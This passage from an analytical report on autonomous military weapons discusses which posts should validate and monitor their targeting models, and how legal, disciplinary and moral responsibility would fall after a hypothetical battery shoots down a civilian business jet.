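| Echelon | Battalion to joint task force | Not specified | Commander of each system, with a senior commander above | Unit, with review at formation level | Joint headquarters down to the unit |
| Training | New skill identifier | No new training | Long practice in simulation | Module at officer and staff colleges | Existing specialist training |
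| Power to stop | Operator or commander | Commander, by ordering hold | Troops nearby, or the weapon's own halting conditions | Commander, by refusing approval | Whoever makes the central decision |

None of the five proposals would give a named officer the authority to approve a retrained model. They also deal mostly with the period before an attack. That suits faults planners can foresee, such as a zone that is too large, but not a classifier that gets slightly worse every day.

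These proposals rest mostly on argument. Deveraux's missions are imaginary, Devitt proposes a method without specifying its legal or operational limits, and the Australian drafts are an invitation for units to experiment. Only the statuses and the targeting cycle have a long record of use, and people did most of the identifying during that time.

### Which organisation could take it on?

Deveraux names two candidates to be the Army's proponent, the Fires Center of Excellence and the Aviation Center of Excellence, which together already handle the Army's requirements for joint fires. A fires school is the better choice for engagement logic, because its soldiers learn to check a target against friendly positions, aircraft and the commander's plan before anyone shoots.

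Army doctrine has not yet assigned this task. Alexei Hoffman, a former forward observer, argues in a Modern War Institute article that the drone doctrine overhaul the Army announced in March 2026 concentrates on who owns, flies and shoots down drones. The manual on observed fires has four sentences on calling for fire through a drone. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division have tried Project Shrike, software that finds a target in a drone's video and writes the request for fire. A soldier accepts or rejects the request on a screen, but no manual specifies what that soldier must know.

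Hoffman wants the Army to create an "unmanned fires observer", qualified to turn a drone's video into an approved strike. In Ukraine he watched a drone team's navigator do the work of an American fire support team in 90 seconds. The new observer could catch a bad recommendation from Shrike, but would need more training to judge whether the software was getting worse.

Army aviation has moved faster on personnel. According to Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’*, a new specialty, 15X, combines the jobs of drone operator and maintainer. The aviation school also runs an advanced course that teaches soldiers from infantry, artillery, cyber and other branches to operate drones. Both concern flying and maintaining the aircraft, and neither appears to include validating or monitoring engagement logic.

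Intelligence staff might be the best monitors. They know what normal traffic looks like in an area and are often the first to learn what a weapon hit. But in many targeting systems they also supply the data that turns out to be wrong, so someone else should review the errors.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would outrank all of these schools. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it aims to address an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. The command will focus on advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command. The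 Army has separate plans for a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) traces to a memo of 1 October.

None of these announced aims makes the command responsible for overseeing engagement logic. A joint command could set one certification standard and keep one mishap database. This would be valuable because Ekelhof found that the regional commands often develop software that does not work with anyone else's. The command would be a poor choice to validate the weapons, since its success will probably depend on fielding them quickly. Tucker (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command is not starting from scratch. One old lesson comes from Patriot, whose testers found faults that nobody fully corrected before the war.

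### Staffing, command and speed

All of this work requires staff. A brigade running ten drone bubbles around the clock, with one certified operator per bubble on each eight-hour shift, would need 30 operators, or 38 if a fifth of them were always ill, on leave or on courses. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Ekelhof that the supply of targeting staff would never meet demand.

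An additional skill identifier eases the staffing problem because it goes to soldiers who already have posts, so it mainly requires time for training. The joint fires observer began this way about 20 years ago, when the Air Force could not supply enough of the specialists who direct air strikes. Monitoring patterns takes fewer people than watching screens, since one analyst could review all ten bubbles each morning. If the brigade could not staff all ten, it could run fewer, though a commander under drone attack would be reluctant to accept that.

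Commanders may object that these posts dilute their authority. If an operator, a lawyer and an analyst can each stop a weapon, the commander cannot count on being able to use it. Hoffman answers a related complaint, that a new qualification would push strike decisions too far down the chain of command. He points out that commanders already delegate such decisions, and that with a qualification, they would know whom they can trust to make them. Terminal attack controllers, for example, already clear aircraft to release weapons, and the commander keeps the legal obligations.

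The same reasoning supports letting junior personnel order a stop, as long as only the commander can lift any restrictions they impose. To lift one, the commander would have to overrule them openly, and the log would record the decision.

The hardest objection to answer is that the Australian procedures cause delay. A legal officer who must answer five questions in 30 seconds has six seconds for each. But two of the questions, on the model's data and the applicable rules of engagement, concern the tool and the mission more than the particular target, so staff could largely answer them before the shift. That would leave about ten seconds for each of the other three. Devitt's directive moves even more of the thinking to a time when nobody is under attack.

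Clear roles can also save time. Hoffman cites Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team, where arranging one strike could take more than half an hour, much of it spent coordinating with other friendly teams so they did not jam each other's drones. A trained mortar crew can answer a call for fire within minutes because the Army wrote down each soldier's job decades ago and has drilled it ever since.

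## Who is accountable when validated logic causes an unlawful or mistaken attack?

Written duties also give an inquiry a starting point when an attack goes wrong. The consequences for the people who held those duties depend on the kind of responsibility at issue. At least five kinds could apply to the same attack, each with its own test.

| Kind | Who answers | What an accuser must show | Possible result |
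|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state whose forces attacked | The attack broke an international obligation, usually whether or not anyone intended it | Compensation, an apology, a promise to change |
| Individual criminal liability | A person who took part | A crime, with the intent or knowledge its definition requires | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A military or civilian superior | Subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish | Prison |
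| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A breach of duty or orders; carelessness can be enough | A reprimand, loss of command, dismissal, sometimes prison |
| Moral blame | Anyone involved | The person could reasonably have known and done better | Reproach, remorse |

A mistaken attack is not necessarily unlawful. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of a satellite-guided bomb that malfunctions and hits a civilian building. Miller thinks this would probably not violate the law of war, because the commander and pilot aimed at a military target and reasonably relied on the bomb's accuracy.

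State responsibility is the easiest kind to establish. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, so a state could not avoid responsibility by blaming its software. The attack must still have broken a rule, for example because the crew skipped a feasible check. States sometimes pay compensation without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people who died on Iran Air Flight 655.

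Criminal liability is much harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. National law can go further, with offences such as manslaughter or dereliction of duty.

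The law lecturer Elliot Winter argues in a JURIST commentary, *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), that the law on who bears responsibility has not caught up with these weapons. This criticism is fairer of the rules for individuals than of the rules for states. Winter favours the approach of the chair of the UN expert group, who wants the weapons to operate under "a responsible chain of command and control". That would not cover everyone who shapes the targeting logic, since an engineer at the manufacturer is outside the military chain of command.

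### What command responsibility requires

To convict a superior for subordinates' crimes, a prosecutor generally has to prove four things:

- the superior had effective control over the subordinates;
- the subordinates committed a crime or were about to;
- the superior knew or should have known;
- the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, or to report or punish it.

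The Rome Statute also requires that the crime resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

A weapon could loosely meet the first condition, since its commander can switch it off. It cannot meet the second, because a crime requires a guilty mind, and no commander could punish a weapon. Miller nevertheless writes that a commander who failed to prevent a weapon's "inappropriate use of force" may be criminally liable. Under the ordinary legal elements, that is true only if a human subordinate committed a crime or the commander's own conduct was criminal. Counting the weapon as a subordinate would in effect make commanders criminally liable for malfunctions. If a government wants to punish reckless use of these weapons, it would do better to create a specific offence.

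The third condition matters most to a commander who has heard that the logic is validated. Miller notes that commanders must look for information that is reasonably available and cannot rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. If a higher headquarters overstated the weapon's reliability, someone there may face discipline for training subordinates badly, but the lower commander may still be liable if the weapon's limits were apparent. Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, told Miller that the issue is whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable.

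To be reasonably confident, the commander of the hypothetical air defence battery would need to know which software version the testers approved, whether the battery is running that version, which conditions the tests covered, and whether anything odd has happened since. The commander would not need to repeat the tests. A staff officer could answer all four questions in a minute if someone keeps the answers current.

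The treaties differ on how far ignorance is an excuse. Additional Protocol I covers superiors who had information that should have alerted them to a breach. The Rome Statute's "should have known" probably also covers a commander who lacked such information because they never arranged to receive it. An unread alarm report on the commander's desk might meet either treaty's standard. If the commander never told anyone to send alarm reports, only the Rome Statute's standard would clearly be met.

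Miller accepts that nobody can be liable for a wholly unforeseeable act by the weapon. He argues that this excuse works only once, because the commander must then investigate and prevent a repeat. This is right for a fault that stays the same, but a learned model may fail next month in an unrelated way, and each retrained version can bring new faults. The argument also assumes that the commander learns of the first accident. If it happens at another battery 500 km away, the commander will know about it only if someone passes on the report.

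### One attack and four people

Suppose the battery uses a learned model to check its identification condition. An engineer retrains the model so that it stops mistaking an ally's training jets for missiles. The new training data include 40 recordings from an exercise in which business jets stood in for cruise missiles, and the recordings are still labelled "missile". The updated model handles the training jets well but mistakes three in ten business jets for missiles.

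A tester at the operational test agency runs the regression test on data containing thousands of airliners but only six business jets. The model identifies all six correctly, which would happen about 12 per cent of the time, and the tester signs off on the test.

About 25 business jets pass the airfield each day, so false identifications rise. The next morning the analyst who supervises the battery's results counts 13 of them, above the alarm level of 12. None led to a shot, because the aircraft were inside the civil corridor. The analyst attributes the count to heavy traffic and does not report it. That evening the commander, who has seen the tester's signature but not the count, authorises automatic mode for two hours. A chartered business jet leaves the corridor to avoid a thunderstorm and turns towards the airfield, and the battery fires on it, killing all eight people on board.

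**The engineer** introduced the fault. Without the wrong labels, the battery would probably have held fire. But the engineer neither intended nor foresaw an attack on civilians, so the engineer did not commit a war crime. If a procedure required the engineer to check where the labels came from, skipping that check would be a breach of duty. The armed forces could discipline a serving engineer for that, but if the engineer worked for a manufacturer, they would usually have to rely on the employer to act and on the terms of the contract. If the engineer had noticed that the labels were wrong and released the model anyway to meet a deadline, a prosecutor might consider manslaughter.

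**The tester** can point to six correct results out of six. By the method used earlier for error-free trials, six successes cannot rule out an error rate of 39 per cent, so the tester had very little evidence about business jets when it signed. Whether it is at fault depends on what it certified. If the test plan set no minimum number of trials for each type of aircraft, the plan's author deserves more of the criticism. If the form stated that the model was safe for this airfield, the tester signed a claim that the evidence did not support. Inventing results would be a far more serious offence.

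**The analyst** is the easiest to discipline, because the log shows that the rule was to investigate at 12 and the count was 13, but missing an alarm is not a war crime. An inquiry would have to find out how many other batteries the analyst was reviewing that morning and whether all the earlier alarms had been false.

**The commander** switched on a weapon that killed civilians, but did not direct an attack at them. Command responsibility fails at its second element, because the analyst was a subordinate but committed no crime, and the engineer and tester worked for other organisations. The commander could still lose the post for not asking about the new model's first day, or for letting it fire before the crew had run it beside the old one. If the count had been in the evening briefing, a charge of recklessness would at least be arguable. After the shootdown, the commander has to suspend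 automatic mode, report and investigate, and could hardly plead ignorance if a second jet went down.

If a court finds that the missed alarm made the precautions inadequate, the state will probably be held in breach of international law. Two or three people will probably face disciplinary proceedings, with no one convicted of a war crime. Honest mistakes made by people often lead to the same outcome.

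### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think learning machines make this worse. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it will do. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to be responsible, and he called this a responsibility gap.

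Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. In his view, programmers who warned users about the weapon's limits cannot fairly be held responsible for choices they could not foresee, and a commander cannot fairly be held responsible once orders no longer determine what the weapon attacks. Punishing the machine would mean nothing because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

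The causes in the business jet case were wrong labels, a small sample and an ignored alarm, and an investigator could trace each to a person or a procedure. Unpredictability played little part. A real accountability gap would require a case without those causes, in which nobody had done anything obviously wrong. That would be so if the labels were right, the model had classified 3,000 business jets without an error, the counts were normal, and the model still mistook this jet for a missile for reasons nobody could discover.

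Miller compares such a case to a stray bomb and considers it inherent in all battlefield technology. Sparrow would presumably answer that a stray bomb misses the target a person chose, while the battery hit the target it had selected. The difference matters less if someone has accepted a measured error rate. Even 3,000 trials without an error are consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 1,000, and a commander who signs off on that rate is accountable for the decision to take the risk. Matthias's argument remains strong when conditions differ so much from the tests that no measured rate applies.

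### Limits set before activation

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can remain in control of a weapon and responsible for it even when they cannot supervise it. They do so by choosing its hardware, the place and time of the attack, and the sensor readings that count as a target. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, human control of the policy loop is what matters.

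Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, so its users keep it away from farms and building sites or launch it at night. If it still hits a bulldozer, the users were in control, because they knew the risk and chose to take it. Wood compares them to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building where civilians might be sheltering.

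Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its user wants. Software that recommends targets can instead be "will-offloading" if analysts approve whatever it lists and stop making their own judgements. Wood limits all this to cases where users are competent and act in good faith, and the weapon does not learn in the field.

This is a good answer to the claim that responsibility requires live supervision, but it is less helpful when several people share the policy loop. Wood mostly writes about a single deployer who understands the weapon, whereas the battery's commander understood the version from before the update. The shot carried out the commander's intention to stop missiles, but it used a definition of "missile" that the engineer had accidentally changed.

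Written limits would still help investigators decide where to look. If the battery fired outside its zone or two-hour window, they should begin with the engineers and testers. Here it fired within both limits, so they need to examine whoever set them as well as the model. A commander who had confined automatic fire to the north, where no friendly or civilian aircraft fly, would probably have saved the business jet even without knowing about the fault.

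Miller derives similar limits from the law. He defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. The commander must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and explain them to subordinates, to limit at least when and where it operates, and to investigate when it does something unexpected. For a weapon that attacks tanks along a road, the commander might choose a stretch far from towns and put up roadblocks. The requirement to investigate, which is unusual in a definition of control, implies that a weapon without adequate records is not under meaningful human control, even if someone watches it closely.

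DiNapoli, in the same Georgetown journal in 2026, defines control more loosely, as the ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and they need more of it in one role if they have less in another. He argues that once a state has ensured such control, whoever exercised it is responsible.

In his example, a commander sends a drone after a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If the description was wrong or fitted several people, the commander and intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, its designers and testers may be. If it could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be at fault.

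Each version of the example has only one fault, but the business jet was destroyed because of three faults together. The engineer, the tester or the analyst could each have prevented it. DiNapoli's rule would make all three people partly responsible, which is reasonable, but it doesn't give an inquiry a way to decide each person's share.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame may go to whoever was closest to the failure, such as the operator. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and those who built it.

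DiNapoli's example is the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. In its first report, the Navy blamed the crew's mistakes and complacency. It later charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. The chief had been responsible for training sailors on the ship's navigation system.

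The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system made those mistakes more likely. The crew was using a backup mode in which another station could take over the steering unilaterally. Control accidentally moved to another station, and the crew became confused. According to reporting that DiNapoli cites, nobody who developed or deployed the system has faced any known consequences.

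People may be inclined to judge this way even when software gives the orders. One experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) described a person who followed an AI's instruction to make money by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the person more than the AI. This is weak evidence about military inquiries, because a deliberate crime is very different from an honest error in a missile battery. Operators also do not always take the blame. American officials cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

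In the business jet case, the analyst is the person most likely to be blamed for a failure they only partly controlled, because there is a written rule and a number in a log to cite against them, and they probably have the lowest rank of the four.

### Measuring the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to measure how much a person contributes to what a person and a machine do together. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 bits when an outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If *Z* is the action taken and *Y* is everything the machine contributed, the human share is

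Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z*|*Y*) ÷ H(*Z*)

H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The formula attributes this remainder to the human. The human's share is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the action and 1 if the output is unrelated to it.

Suppose the battery's software labels 20 of every 100 tracks as missiles. The fire control officer approves firing at 18 of them, vetoes the other two, and never fires at anything else.

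- The battery fires at 18 per cent of tracks, so H(*Z*) is 0.680 bits.
- Among tracks labelled "missile", the 90–10 split between firing and holding has an entropy of 0.469 bits. These are a fifth of all tracks, and the rest add no uncertainty, so H(*Z*|*Y*) is 0.094 bits.
- The human share is 0.094 ÷ 0.680, or about 14 per cent.

An officer who approved all 20 would have a share of zero. An officer who tossed a coin for each, and so approved about 10, would have a share of about 43 per cent, three times that of the officer who vetoed two after careful checks.

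That comparison shows why causal share is not the same as blame. The formula measures how far a person's actions depart from the machine's output, whether or not the person has good reasons. An officer who approves everything without looking scores zero, as does one who checks every track thoroughly and finds the software right each time, but the first may be badly at fault for failing to check.

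Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, which they separate from role responsibility (a person's assigned duties), legal liability and moral responsibility. Their main conclusion is about design. In their simulated weapon, the human share of causal responsibility falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, provided that both weigh errors the same way. The share is the same whether the person must approve each attack or can only veto it, although the model ignores time pressure. The model also assumes constant conditions and a rational operator who knows how good the machine is.

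Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students. Each student judged whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter group, as if inspecting factory goods, while a red or green light showed a classifier's output. The task was easy for half the students and hard for the rest, and every student worked with both a good and a poor classifier.

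| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except when students had both the hard task and the good classifier. Those students overrated their own judgement and would have scored better by just following the light, so the more they contributed, the worse their decisions were. Students rated their own contribution fairly accurately, and they judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own.

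A second experiment, with 30 students, kept the task hard and the classifier good, but set one version of the classifier to put far more weight on not missing a defect. The model predicts that people should rely on that version much less, which raises their share of responsibility from 12 to 73 per cent. Across both experiments, the predictions correlated strongly with what students did and how responsible they felt, though none of the students was making decisions under missile attack.

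The entropy formula needs many events, but an inquiry usually concerns one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two substitutes, the share of the information that came from the person and how reasonable the person's choice was given everything known at the time. In its example, a classifier reports a signal, but the person's own observation strongly suggests there is none. Taken together, the two leave an 8 per cent chance that the signal is real. The person rejects the signal, which turns out to be real. By these measures, the person supplied 79 per cent of the information and made an entirely reasonable choice.

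This is closer to what an inquiry needs, because it judges the decision by the evidence available rather than the result. But the answer depends on the penalty assigned to each error. With the penalties in the example, accepting the signal is the better choice above a probability of 40 per cent. If the penalty for a false acceptance were 100 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 79 per cent. For the battery, someone would have to decide how many points a business jet is worth, and an engineer has no special authority to do that.

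### Named posts and scapegoats

Assigning people to posts does not turn a careless mistake into a war crime, so it cannot close the gap in international criminal law. It is much more useful for military discipline, which depends on someone having had a duty. Without the rule to investigate at 12, the analyst would have broken no instruction, and the inquiry might have found only that "the staff" should have been more alert.

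Dividing the checks among several posts can also make it harder to hold any one person responsible. The commander relied on the tester, the tester assumed the labels were right, and the engineer expected the test to catch any error. In the change procedure proposed earlier, a senior operations officer at the combatant command approves each retrained model. That officer should also be accountable for whether the checks work together, for instance whether the test data include enough examples of every type of aircraft that uses the airfield.

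Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an operator has a role without the authority to carry it out, and warn that this can expose people to unjustified legal liability. Before disciplining the analyst, an inquiry should establish whether the analyst had the training, the time and the power to suspend automatic mode. If not, it should examine whoever designed the post. For example, an analyst who must review ten batteries in half an hour has three minutes for each, and the inquiry should examine the decision of the officer who approved that workload.

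### Records for an inquiry

DiNapoli acknowledges in a footnote that any serious assessment of responsibility starts with traceability and record-keeping. For the business jet, investigators would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Raw radar data, with the model's score for the track | What the battery detected and why it fired |
| Software version, threshold, zone and time limits in force | Whether it stayed within its orders |
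| Training recordings, with the source of every label | Whether the engineer could have found the fault |
| Test results by aircraft type, with the number of each | What the tester's signature was worth |
| Daily counts, alarms, replies and the analyst's workload | Whether the analyst had a fair chance to act |
| The commander's briefing and signed authorisation | What the commander knew or should have known |
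| Reports of similar faults elsewhere, with the names of recipients | Whether anyone already had warning |

Miller thinks these weapons will probably need "understandable AI", because investigators could not otherwise discover why one made an unforeseen decision. Explanations would help, but investigators can learn part of the reason from saved copies of the software and data. They could run the jet's track through the old and new models. If the old one scores it at 0.30 and the new one at 0.98, the update caused the error. They could then retrain the new model several times without the 40 exercise recordings. If the score falls each time, the labels are very probably the cause.

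Someone outside the battery's chain of command should hold copies, because the commander and the test agency each have reasons to favor a particular explanation. Deveraux proposes putting technical experts on the investigating team, which would help with the replays as long as those experts did not build the model.

An analyst who expects every logged doubt to become evidence may stop logging doubts. The American military deals with this in aviation by running safety investigations separately from legal ones and restricting the use of what witnesses tell the safety investigators. A force could do the same for engagement logic. Both investigations would have the counts and software versions, but only the safety investigators, who are trying to prevent another shootdown, would get the analyst's account of why 13 looked normal.
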